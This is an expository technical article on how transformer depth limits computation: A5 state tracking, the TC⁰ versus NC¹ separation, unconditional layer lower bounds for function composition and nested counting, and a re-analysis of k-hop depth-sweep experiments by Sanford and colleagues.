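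In A5, the combinations never run out. Let $x$ rotate the first three places of ABCDE and $y$ the last three. The four parts give

$$\text{ABCDE} \to \text{CABDE} \to \text{CAEBD} \to \text{AECBD} \to \text{AEBDC}.$$

A and D are back where they started, while B, C and E have moved around places 2, 3 and 5. The result is another rotation of three places, like $x$ and $y$. Combining it with a rotation that shares exactly one place with it, such as one of places 1, 2 and 4, gives another rotation of three places, and this step can be repeated indefinitely. This needs five objects, because two sets of three that share one member contain five distinct members.

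The machine in the table above is non-solvable with only five states, though Liu and colleagues give 60 as the minimum for a non-solvable automaton. Their figure is the size of A5, the smallest non-solvable group. The symbol *b* followed by four *a*'s swaps states 3 and 4 and leaves the others alone. That swap and the rotation *a* generate all 120 permutations of the five states, which include A5.

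*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares $A_5$ with two other groups of 60 elements. One is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The other is $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which pairs the even permutations of four objects with a counter modulo 5. Order matters in this group, but it is solvable. All three tasks have the same number of symbols and states, so any difference in the depth they need must come from how the elements combine. In theory, a fixed depth is enough for the two comparison groups at every sequence length.

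Even a task as ordinary as keeping track of where five balls are through a series of swaps requires non-solvable tracking. "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" proves that tracking a chess position is at least as hard as tracking the balls when the notation gives only the starting and ending square of each move.

### TC⁰, NC¹ and the case against constant depth

The argument that A5 needs growing depth compares TC⁰, which came up with graph connectivity, with another class of Boolean circuits, NC¹. In both, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, $n$. The difference is in the depth and the kind of gate:

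- TC⁰ circuits have constant depth. Their AND, OR and majority gates can take any number of inputs, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
- NC¹ circuits have depth proportional to $\log n$, but each AND or OR gate takes only two inputs.

NC¹ contains TC⁰, but whether the two are equal is an open question. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture that they differ as widely believed.

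Fixed-depth transformers fit inside TC⁰ because a constant-depth circuit can simulate each layer. A number with $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can replace any operation on a few such numbers. Attention adds up contributions from all $n$ positions, which are too many for such a table, but circuits with majority gates can compute the sum in constant depth.

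A5, on the other hand, is as hard as anything in NC¹. Barrington proved this in 1986, and the four-part combination shows why. Suppose $x$ and its undoing happen only if the first input bit is 1, and $y$ and its undoing only if the second is 1. If both bits are 1, the letters end up as AEBDC. Otherwise everything cancels and they end up as ABCDE, so the final order gives the AND of the two bits.

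The result is again a rotation of three places, so it can replace $x$ or $y$ in a larger combination, which then computes the AND of two smaller results. A NOT needs only one extra fixed move, which can merge with the move beside it, and an OR can be built from ANDs and NOTs. Each level of the circuit makes the list of moves at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a list of at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ moves, which is polynomial in $n$. Each move depends on a single input bit, so writing the list takes almost no computation.

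If a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width could track A5 at every length, it could evaluate every NC¹ circuit, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. Liu and colleagues proved the same implication for every non-solvable automaton. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as conjectured, the solvable automata are exactly those that a constant-depth network can simulate at all lengths, given polynomial width and logarithmic precision.

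This is a worst-case statement, but for A5 random strings are hard too. Any string $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$ can be randomized by choosing random elements $r_1, \dots, r_n$, then replacing $g_1$ with $g_1 r_1$ and each later $g_i$ with $r_{i-1}^{-1} g_i r_i$. The random elements cancel between neighbours, so the new product is the old one times $r_n$, which is easy to remove. The new string is uniformly random whatever the original was. A network that was right on 90% of random strings could therefore solve any string by taking a majority vote over several randomized copies.

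*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger result by Miles and Viola. If the conjecture holds, the accuracy of any fixed-depth transformer on random A5 strings falls toward 1 in 60, the rate of pure guessing, as the strings get longer. This makes random strings a fairer test for A5 than for k-hop. But like the k-hop bound, this limit applies only as the input grows, so a four-layer network that tracks A5 perfectly over 30 symbols would not contradict it.

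### No proof that the depth must be logarithmic

The theorem rules out constant depth and nothing more. Depth proportional to $\log \log n$, for example, would be consistent with it.

At polynomial width, A5 needs fewer than a logarithmic number of layers, since the tree doesn't have to be binary. If each position multiplies $b$ elements at once with a lookup table, the table has $60^b$ entries and the tree has about $\log n / \log b$ rounds. For 729 symbols, combining elements in pairs takes 3,600 entries and ten rounds, while combining them in threes takes 216,000 entries and six rounds. If $b$ grows in proportion to $\log n$, the table stays polynomial in size and the number of rounds is of order $\log n / \log \log n$, which grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. Such tables are allowed in theory, but they soon become impractically large. For 65,536 symbols in groups of 16, the table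 has about $3 \times 10^{28}$ entries.

The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture implies that k-hop and connectivity need logarithmic depth, but it doesn't give a lower bound for A5. A cluster can multiply a million elements of A5 in a constant number of rounds: each of 1,000 machines multiplies 1,000 consecutive elements, and one more machine multiplies the 1,000 results. The difficulty of A5 is in the computation within each machine, and the conjecture's model counts only rounds. Theorists therefore know only that logarithmic depth is enough for A5.

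### The tree in a standard transformer

Merrill and Sabharwal object that the weights in the tree of Liu and colleagues depend on the length of the string, so no single network handles all lengths. They add that the tree leaves out residual connections and relies on a special positional encoding, and that it is unclear whether a standard transformer could implement it. Their own construction keeps the residual connections and uses the same weights at every length. It runs a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, followed by nine final layers.

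Every token starts active and holds the function of its own symbol. In each round, an active token fetches the function stored at the previous active token and composes it with its own. Every second active token then becomes inactive, so the remaining ones cover blocks twice as long. An end marker collects any unpaired block. For 11 symbols, it collects blocks of one, two and eight, and composes their functions in the right order.

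Fetching and composing take four layers. Deciding which tokens drop out takes eight, because each token has to count the active tokens up to its own position and check whether the number is even. These two jobs run in parallel, so a round costs eight layers. If the layers don't have to share weights, the designer can build the round number into each layer, and the decision takes only one. The result is a family of ordinary networks, one for each length, with

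$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. With 32 layers, $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ can be at most 6, so the longest string has 64 symbols.

Merrill and Sabharwal give two other figures for 32 layers. Their introduction gives 107, which comes from solving the formula without rounding the logarithm up ($2^{(32-5)/4} \approx 107.6$). But a string of 107 symbols needs seven rounds and so 33 layers. Their corollary gives about 54, which is correct but lower than necessary, because it replaces the rounded logarithm with the upper limit $1 + \log_2 n$. Their introduction also omits the rounding for an 80-layer network, so it gives 440,000 symbols where the formula gives 262,144.

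| Construction | Layers for $n$ symbols | Longest string, 32 layers | Longest string, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer, new weights for each length | $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ | about 4.3 billion | about $10^{24}$ |
| Standard layers, new weights for each length | $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ | 64 | 262,144 |
| Standard layers, one looped set of weights | $8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$ | 4 | 256 |

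All three constructions use logarithmic depth, but the longest string they can handle with 32 layers ranges from four symbols to over four billion. The theory therefore doesn't predict how deep a trained network must be to track A5 over, for example, 100 symbols. It does suggest that each doubling of the length should require about the same number of extra layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's training runs, each doubling took 4.8 extra layers, which is between the figures for their two constructions.

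### Width as a substitute for depth

As with connectivity, making a fixed-depth transformer polynomially wider is not enough. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the transformer stays in TC⁰ if a simple enough procedure can generate its weights for each input length. Adding a polynomial number of blank tokens also leaves it in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, such a transformer can therefore track A5 at all lengths only if its width grows faster than any polynomial.

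The theorem doesn't show that width must grow exponentially, although Merrill and Sabharwal describe the predicted growth that way when they discuss their experiments. A tree with two rounds, each combining about $\sqrt{n}$ elements, needs a table with $60^{\sqrt{n}}$ entries. For 100 symbols, that is about $6 \times 10^{17}$ entries, compared with $60^{100}$ for a table of every possible string. Both tables are impractically large, but $60^{\sqrt{n}}$ grows much more slowly than an exponential in $n$.

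Writing out intermediate tokens before answering doesn't help either if their number grows only with $\log n$. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer with that many extra tokens is still in TC⁰, while a logarithmic number of extra layers is enough to simulate every finite automaton.

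## Unconditional lower bounds and tasks predicted to need one layer per step

The claims that k-hop, connectivity and A5 need growing depth depend on conjectures. For a few other tasks, theorists have proved that depth matters without relying on any conjecture. Some of these results suggest that a task needs one layer per step, whereas pointer doubling would need only about $\log_2 k$ layers for $k$ steps. Most of the proofs work by counting the bits that one part of the input can pass to another in a single layer.

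### One layer

The shortest proof is for the one-hop task and starts from a game. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know her $i$-th bit. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know $i$, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. If she sent fewer, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them when $i$ is a position where they differ.

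*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* turns this game into a string of $n = 2k+1$ symbols. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except that he puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the very end. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the string is

$$0 \; 1 \; 0 \; 0 \; ? \; 1 \; 0 \; 1 \; ?$$

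The one-hop answer at the final position is the symbol after the previous question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the task. At the final position, each coordinate of a head's output has the form

$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B},$$

where $Z_A$ is the total attention weight on Alice's positions before normalization and $A$ is the weighted sum of their values. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same quantities for Bob's positions. The query comes from a question mark at a known position, so Alice can compute her two quantities without knowing $i$. She sends $A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$, rounded to a few times $p$ bits, and Bob adds his own part and reads off the answer. Over $H$ heads of width $m$, her message has about $C \cdot mHp$ bits for a small constant $C$. It must have at least $k$, so $mHp$ has to grow in proportion to $n$.

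This argument fails with a second layer. After the first layer, each of Alice's positions can hold the symbol just before it, which belongs to Bob, so she can no longer compute her share alone. Two layers with a constant number of heads, constant width and order $\log n$ bits of precision are enough. The one-layer size grows only linearly with the string's length, and is "exponentially larger" only in the sense that $n$ is exponentially larger than $\log n$.

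The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 heads per layer, each returning 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one such layer can pass on 12,288 bits, so the proof doesn't rule out that a one-layer network of that size could succeed on strings shorter than about 25,000 tokens. If such a network fails on short strings, the proof doesn't explain why.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a similar bound for composing two functions. Their prompts list everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and end with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" If each table has $n$ entries and each head returns $d$ numbers, one layer cannot answer every such question when

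$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down an arbitrary table of professions. The left-hand side is the maximum number of bits that this part of the prompt can pass to the query token. For the GPT-2 layer above, the bound starts to apply at about 1,200 people.

This bound also covers the average case. If the layer can pass on $R$ fewer bits than necessary, it answers at least a fraction $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ of random questions wrongly. A layer that can pass on only half the necessary bits would therefore get at least one sixth of the questions wrong, though it could still get the rest right.

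This proof hardly depends on composition, because the asker learns the name of John's mother without any communication. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument works for a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer must appear at the last token. In the first layer, that token's query is computed before the token has received the name Einstein, so one layer has to bring in the name and a later one has to use it to look up the birthplace.

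The method works only for one layer, because after that the representation of each part of the prompt may already contain information about the other parts. For deeper networks, Peng and colleagues also rely on conjectures.

### $L$ layers and $L+1$ layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a way around this for networks with a causal mask, which they call decoders. They describe their theorem as the first unconditional lower bound for multi-layer decoders.

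Their task is $L$-sequential function composition. The prompt contains a starting value $z_0$, tables for $L$ functions $z_1, \dots, z_L$, and a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The first step is an ordinary lookup, $i_1 = z_1(z_0)$. Each later step also needs one component of the query:

$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L-1.$$

The answer is $i_L$. The tables appear in reverse order, from $z_L$ to $z_1$, followed by $z_0$. The final token contains the whole query.

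For example, take $L = 2$, $z_0 = 3$ and $z_1(3) = 5$. If $z_2(1,5) = 2$ and $z_2(2,5) = 7$, the answer is 2 when $w_1 = 1$ and 7 when $w_1 = 2$. Earlier tokens can compute the 5, but only the last token can determine whether the answer is 2 or 7.

With $L+1$ layers the task is easy. The last token fetches $z_0$ in the first layer, $i_1$ in the second, and so on, with one head per layer and a width that grows only as a power of $\log n$. With $L$ layers, a decoder fails whenever

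$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt and $d$ is the width of a head. For any fixed $L$, the size of an $L$-layer decoder must therefore grow as a power of $n$, while one more layer makes a far smaller network sufficient.

That power is only 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. A two-layer network with one head, 64 coordinates and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 1{,}024$, so the theorem covers it only for prompts of at least $1{,}024^{256} = 2^{2560}$ tokens, which no experiment can reach. The theorem also applies only to $L$ up to about $\log\log n$. It proves that one more layer can make an enormous difference in the limit, but it gives no layer count for any network anyone might train.

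### How the proof works

The proof replaces the transformer with a line of players, one for each table, one for $z_0$ and one for the query. Each layer becomes a round in which every player questions the players who hold earlier parts of the prompt. Each of those players can reply with at most $2Hdp$ bits for every token the questioner holds.

A player who replies may use everything that the questioner knows, but forgets it when the round ends. This reflects the causal mask.

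The table $z_{\ell+1}$ has an entry for every pair $(w_\ell, i_\ell)$, so it is $n_\ell$ times as long as $z_\ell$, where $n_\ell$ is the number of values $w_\ell$ can take. Chen and colleagues make $n_\ell$ much larger than $Hdp$, so the player with $z_\ell$ can learn only a small fraction of $z_{\ell+1}$ in any round.

The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of rounds. After $\ell$ rounds, the proof keeps a large set of possible contents for the tables $z_\ell, \dots, z_L$, all of which have produced the same messages to the players further right. Such a set exists because the messages are too short to distinguish most of the possibilities. The proof also keeps a set of inputs for the players further right, varied enough that $i_{\ell-1}$ can still take many values.

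In the next round, the players to the right of $z_\ell$ still can't tell which of the remaining versions of $z_\ell$ is the real one. Their questions therefore can't depend on it, and they can't ask for the entry of $z_{\ell+1}$ that it leads to. This lets the proof fix another round of messages without ruling out too many possibilities. After $L$ rounds, the player with the query has seen identical messages for two versions of $z_L$ that differ in an entry some query needs, so the player's answer to that query is wrong for one of them.

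### What the extra arguments do

The theorem would be false without the extra arguments $w_\ell$. The task would then be plain pointer chasing, with each table's successor somewhere to its left, and doubling would solve it in order $\log L$ layers, which is far fewer than $L$ when $L$ is large.

With the extra arguments, an entry of $z_1$ whose value is 5 doesn't determine which of the $n_1$ entries $z_2(\cdot, 5)$ comes next. Keeping all of them would take more space than a narrow vector has.

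The query $w$ prevents doubling only because it comes last. An encoder, which is a transformer without the causal mask, can copy $w$ to every position in its first layer and then double. Chen and colleagues give a construction with at most $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers. For $L = 16$ that is at most 9 layers, while a small decoder needs 17 once the prompt is long enough. A decoder should also be able to double if the query token came first, because every position could then read $w$, and the later lookups all read earlier positions anyway. The predicted depth would then grow logarithmically with $L$ instead of linearly.

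The proof can't easily be adapted to encoders. Chen and colleagues show that proving that 18-layer encoders need a size of even $n^\epsilon$ for some task in NP would be a breakthrough on depth-three circuits, a problem on which theorists have made very little progress.

Writing each intermediate result $i_\ell$ as a new token also removes the difficulty. One layer of modest size is then enough, because each new token can also carry $w$. The number of tokens must grow with the chain's length. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs order $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ such tokens for sufficiently long chains of functions on $n$ elements.

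### Relations in the weights

In the tasks so far, the prompt contains the functions. A language model can also learn facts during training and then answer a question such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" with nothing else in the prompt. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, proved a bound for this setting. Each relation $r$ is a function on a set $\mathcal{E}$ of entities, and the question names $r_k, \dots, r_1$ and then an entity $e$. If the attention weights do not depend on $e$, and $k \le |\mathcal{E}| - 2$, then for some choice of relations

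$$L \cdot p \cdot d \cdot H \ge \frac{k}{8},$$

where $d$ is the width of the network.

In a network of fixed width, precision and number of heads, the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to $k$. But doubling the width does as much to satisfy the bound as doubling the depth.

The proof uses another one-message game, in which Alice knows the relations and Bob knows $e$. Because $e$ comes after the relations, the causal mask keeps it from affecting the relation tokens, so Alice can compute that part of the network alone. Each of the last four tokens receives one vector per head and layer from her part, for a total of $4LpdH$ bits. The attention weights don't depend on $e$, so she can send these vectors without knowing it. The same message must work for every $e$, so it must describe what the combined relations do to every entity, and there can be at most $2^{4LpdH}$ different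 combined functions.

Yao and colleagues need only two relations to produce many combined functions. The entities form a ring, with one extra entity that acts as a sink. The relation $f$ moves everything on the ring forward by one place. The relation $g$ sends whatever is in the first place to the sink and leaves the rest alone. After $k$ moves, the contents of the sink determine exactly when $g$ occurred, so every sequence without two $g$'s in a row gives a different function. There are five such sequences for $k = 3$, and at least $(3/2)^k$ in general. Taking logarithms gives $4LpdH \ge k\log_2(3/2) > k/2$, which implies the bound.

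The constant is too weak to explain the results of small experiments. The smallest GPT-2 model has $d = 768$ and $H = 12$, so with 16-bit numbers $8pdH$ is 1,179,648. The theorem doesn't rule out even a one-layer network of this size until the question has more than a million hops. With 500 entities, the theorem covers at most 498 hops. It is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that their trained networks looked up one entity after another in successive layers, but it doesn't imply that they would.

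The restriction on attention excludes any network that uses the entity it has just found to decide where to look next. Every lookup in k-hop works that way, so this bound does not apply to tasks where the facts are in the prompt. Yao and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for facts in the weights, because they see no obvious way for attention that depends on $e$ to help.

Their proof needs this restriction, though. If attention could depend on $e$, the game would have to allow messages in both directions. Bob could then send Alice the name of the entity, which takes nine bits for 500 entities, and she could send back the answer in another nine. Whether the bound holds without the restriction was still an open question when they wrote.

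### Nested counting

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) obtained a linear prediction without limiting the width. C-RASP is a small programming language for computations based on counting. A program can test the current symbol, count the positions up to and including the current one where a condition holds, and compare sums of these counts. The condition inside a count may itself contain counts, and a program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another.

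Recognizing balanced parentheses takes depth 2. The string must have as many left parentheses as right ones, which takes one level of counting to check. The string "())(" passes that test but is not balanced, because its first three symbols include more right parentheses than left. The program therefore also counts the positions where right parentheses are ahead and checks that this count is zero. This takes a second level because the program uses the first-level counts to decide which positions to count.

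Yang and colleagues prove that programs of depth $k$ recognize the same languages as a class of transformers with $k$ layers. These transformers use softmax attention with a causal mask, have no position encodings, and receive a marker at the start of the string. They round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except in the sums inside attention. Without that exception, attention weights would all round to zero on long enough inputs. The same parameters must work for every input length.

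They then prove that each additional level of nesting adds expressive power, so for every $k$ there is a language that $k$ layers can recognize and $k-1$ cannot. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, and it holds however wide the layers are, as long as the width is the same for all input lengths.

Each language in the proof consists of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks, such as some $a$'s, then some $b$'s, then some $a$'s for three blocks. A program of depth $k$ can check for $k$ blocks with nested tests that look for a $b$ with an $a$ before it, then an $a$ with such a $b$ before it, and so on. One level isn't enough for two blocks, because it can use only the total number of each symbol and the last symbol, which are the same for *aabb* and *abab*.

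Yang and colleagues' summary of the hierarchy, that depth $k$ handles $k+2$ blocks but not $k+3$, fits an easier version of the task, in which every string follows the pattern and the network only has to identify the block it has reached. One layer can then handle three blocks: no $b$ so far means the first block, a current $b$ means the second, and a current $a$ with an earlier $b$ means the third. The summary can't be right for accepting or rejecting arbitrary strings, because one layer would then have to tell *aabba* from *ababa*, which also have the same totals and last symbol. In both versions, each additional block requires one more layer.

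The proof removes one level at a time. A string of $a$'s and $b$'s traces a path in a plane whose axes are the number of each letter so far. Each innermost comparison of counts divides this plane along a straight line. The plane contains a large rectangle that none of these lines cross, so each comparison is always true or always false inside it. Fixing the beginning and end of the string keeps the rest of the path inside the rectangle, so constants can replace the comparisons. After enough repetitions, only one level remains. It can't detect the order of the letters, but the remaining strings still differ in order, which is a contradiction.

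The lack of position encodings matters a lot for these languages. If a network can fetch the preceding symbol, two layers are enough for any fixed number of blocks, because the first can mark every place where the letter changes and the second can count the marks. Yang and colleagues also prove a strict hierarchy for networks with position encodings such as RoPE and ALiBi, but block languages this simple could not separate the levels for a network that can fetch the preceding symbol.

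### Why some predictions are linear and others logarithmic

None of these results contradicts the logarithmic constructions, because the tasks and networks differ in ways that decide whether doubling can work.

| Task | Where the steps are | Can earlier tokens combine them? | Predicted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop | in the string | yes, every position follows its own pointer | order $\log k$ |
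| A5 | one function per symbol | yes, the product is always one of 60 | order $\log n$ is enough |
| Composition with late arguments | in tables in the prompt | no, a narrow vector can't hold all the cases | $L+1$ |
| Relations in the weights | one relation per token | yes, if a vector can hold the combined function | order $\log k$ if wide, linear in $k$ if narrow and restricted |
| Alternating blocks | in the order of the symbols | not by nested counting without position encodings | linear in the number of blocks |

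K-hop and the task of Chen and colleagues are the most similar pair. In both, the functions are in the prompt and each lookup goes to an earlier position. But in k-hop, the next pointer at each position doesn't depend on the question, so the model can start from all positions at once.

The order of the tables matters too. If $z_1$ came first and $z_L$ last, a causal mask would prevent entries of $z_1$ from attending to $z_2$, and the usual form of doubling would fail even without extra arguments. The k-hop lower bound avoids this problem by repeating the list of edges.

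The predicted depth for a task can also depend on the type of network. Recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, can't look back at earlier positions, so they need at least $k$ layers to solve k-hop when their memory is small compared with the input, as Sanford and colleagues show.

For relations in the weights, the prediction depends mostly on width. The relation tokens come before the entity, so a transformer can combine their functions in a tree, as it can with the symbols of an automaton. This satisfies the restriction of Yao and colleagues because combining the functions doesn't require knowing $e$. For A5, the combined function is one of 60, which takes six bits regardless of the string's length. For arbitrary relations on $|\mathcal{E}|$ entities, it can take up to $|\mathcal{E}|\log_2|\mathcal{E}|$ bits, and the linear bound requires the number of entities to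 grow with the number of hops.

With 500 entities, a complete combined function takes about 4,500 bits. One vector in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, so the function would fit. If the feed-forward part can combine two such tables, a network of that width could answer $k$-hop questions in about $\log_2 k$ layers plus a few more. When a trained network of this size uses one layer or more per hop, the theorems don't explain why. The cause is more likely to be which solutions are easy to learn in training.

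## Depth sweeps on the k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 6 layers on k-hop. The number of hops the networks could follow roughly doubled with each added layer, and the deepest network's attention maps resemble pointer doubling. However, the limits on hops at each depth are less sharp than the paper describes, and they are lower than the formula in its theorem gives.

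### One network for 17 tasks

Each input had 100 tokens, the hop count $k$ followed by 99 letters. The hop count was random, from 0 to 16, and zero hops meant copying the input. Each network learned all 17 tasks at once and had to give an answer at every position. It trained for 100,000 steps on 3.2 million strings, or about 188,000 for each hop count. All depths used the same learning rate, $10^{-4}$, and the experiments ran on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

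Mixing hop counts probably made the long chains easier to learn, since a network that can follow four hops already has most of what it needs to follow eight. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studied a closely related retrieval task and found that the attention heads that solve it emerged only when the training data contained an implicit curriculum, and always in the same order. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also builds a curriculum into its two-hop training, by sometimes using the one-hop answer as the target. Networks trained only on 16 hops might therefore have needed more layers than these did, or might not have learned the task at all.

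Sanford and colleagues list one network for each combination of depth, width and training set, so their results don't show how much the error would vary between random seeds.

### How many hops each depth could follow

They summarize the limit as doubling with each layer, from one hop for two layers to 16 hops for six. We can check this against the full grid of errors, part of which appears in the table. Each entry is the percentage of wrong answers among positions that have a real answer, averaged over 100 strings per hop count.

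| Layers | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 7 hops | 8 hops | 15 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 42 | 62 | 66 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 15 | 42 | 46 | 69 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11 | 22 | 58 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 38 | 41 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

Guessing among four letters would give an error of about 75% at 16 hops, so the two-layer network learned almost nothing about chains that long.

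Sanford and colleagues place the threshold at $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, as in their theorem. By that formula, three, four and five layers should be enough for 3, 7 and 15 hops, but the errors there grow with depth, from 4.8% to 11% to 38%. The corrected formula, $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$, fits much better. It gives 2, 4 and 8 hops for the same depths, where the errors are 0.8%, 1.5% and 3.7%.

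They also describe "a sharp phase transition" at the threshold. The two-layer network's error does jump there, from 1% at one hop to 14% at two. In the deeper networks the error rises more gradually, with no jump at the predicted limit. With five layers, for example, the predicted limit is 8 hops, and the errors at 7, 8, 9 and 10 hops are 1.7%, 3.7%, 5.8% and 10%.

The measured limit therefore depends on how much error is allowed. The next table compares the largest number of hops at three error cutoffs with three predictions. "One hop per layer" means the first layer looks up the preceding letters and each later layer follows one hop.

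| Layers | One hop per layer | Corrected formula | Printed formula | Error up to 1% | Error up to 5% | Error up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 31 | 10 | 15 | 16 or more |

At the 5% cutoff, going from two layers to six raises the limit from 1 hop to 15, an average factor of 1.97 per layer. At 1%, the networks with two to five layers appear to gain one hop per layer, and only the six-layer network clearly does better. At 10%, the limits for two to five layers are 1, 3, 6 and 10, which equal $L(L-1)/2$ for $L$ layers. That formula gives 15 for six layers, close to the longest chain in the test.

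The error rates can't distinguish doubling from this slower, quadratic growth. Testing eight-layer models would help, because doubling predicts 64 hops at that depth and the quadratic formula predicts 28. The strings would have to be longer, since 64 hops cover about 192 places.

The sweep shows that the six-layer network does not work by following one hop per layer. At that rate it would complete only 5 of the 16 hops and have to guess the other 11, but it was right at 94% of the positions.

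The measured error also depends heavily on which answers are scored. One of the paper's attention plots gives the four-layer network's error at 16 hops as 32%, but the grid gives 61%. The plot's label probably counts wrong answers as a share of all positions, about half of which have no real answer at 16 hops. By that measure, the network's error stops rising after about 13 hops, even though its error on the real answers keeps rising.

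### Why the lower bound doesn't explain the failures

The conditional lower bound for k-hop applies only when width times heads is below about $k^{1-\epsilon}$. The narrower networks have width 128 and four heads, so the product is 512, while $k$ is at most 16. For networks of this size, the bound could apply only to chains of more than 512 hops, and the hard strings in its proof would then have over a million symbols.

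The bound is therefore consistent with the shallow networks' partial success. Sanford and colleagues attribute that success to the large width and to the random strings over a small alphabet.

A small calculation shows how these could work together. In these strings, a hop moves one place to the left with probability 1/3, and each extra place multiplies the probability by 2/3. If a network copied the ten preceding letters into the vector at each position, its feed-forward part could answer about 86% of two-hop questions from those letters, without a second lookup. The two-layer network was also right at 86% of positions on two hops. The match may be a coincidence, since Sanford and colleagues did not test whether the network works this way.

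For 16 hops, the same trick would need about 50 letters on average, and there are far too many strings of that length for a lookup table. A larger alphabet would also make the trick less useful for short chains. With 26 letters, the average hop would be 25 places long, so the ten preceding letters would rarely be enough even for one hop.

### Width and the number of training strings

In the wider series, doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but it took many more parameters. An extra layer adds about 198,000 parameters at width 128, while doubling the width of the five-layer network adds almost 3 million. The series doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the wider vectors or the extra heads, because both doubled together.

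Sanford and colleagues summarize the effects of depth $L$ and width $m$ in one rule, with unspecified constants, under which the error is small when $L \log m$ is large enough compared with $\log k$. If depth and width affected the error only through $L \log m$, increasing the width from 128 to 256 would multiply this quantity by 8/7, equivalent to adding about 0.3 layers to a two-layer network or 0.7 to a five-layer one. This is less than the full layer they observed, but two widths are not enough to determine the right form of the rule.

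They also trained the narrower networks on a fixed set of strings. With 3,000 strings, each used about 1,070 times, errors were only slightly higher than with fresh strings. With 1,000 strings, most networks overfitted and did badly on most hop counts, though the deeper networks still did better on short chains such as three hops.

The attention maps from the 1,000-string runs help explain the difference. On three hops, layers 4, 5 and 6 of the six-layer network each had heads that followed one hop, so the network could follow the chain hop by hop. The four-layer network had such heads only in layers 3 and 4, and it did fairly well on two hops but poorly on three.

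Neither network learned pointer doubling. It wouldn't have helped with three hops, since four layers are enough in principle whether a network uses doubling or follows one hop per layer. The four-layer network failed because training didn't produce any one-hop heads in layer 2.

### Where the heads look

An attention map has one row for each position and contains the weights that this position gives to the others. Sanford and colleagues compared the map $A$ of each head with an ideal map $B$, in which every position puts all its weight on the place exactly $j$ hops away. Their score is

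$$\langle A, B \rangle = \frac{\lVert A \odot B \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert B \rVert},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The score is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they never overlap. A head that always split its weight evenly between the right place and one wrong place would score about 0.35.

The heads in layer 1 score between 0.32 and 0.34 for one hop, which is very weak evidence that they follow pointers. One hop in three lands on the preceding letter, so a head that always attends to the preceding letter scores about 0.33.

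The table shows the heads with high scores in the six-layer network on 16 hops. The scores are averages over ten strings. The second column shows where each layer would attend if the network used pointer doubling.

| Layer | Pointer doubling looks | Trained heads look (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hop away | 1 hop (0.88 and 0.92) |
| 3 | 1 hop away | 1 hop (0.93 twice) |
| 4 | 2 hops away | 1 hop (0.93), 2 hops (0.90), 3 hops (0.79) |
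| 5 | 4 hops away | 1 hop (0.93), 3 hops (0.89 and 0.90), 5 hops (0.81) |
| 6 | 8 hops away | 5 hops (0.74), 7 hops (0.82), 8 hops (0.77), 9 hops (0.65) |

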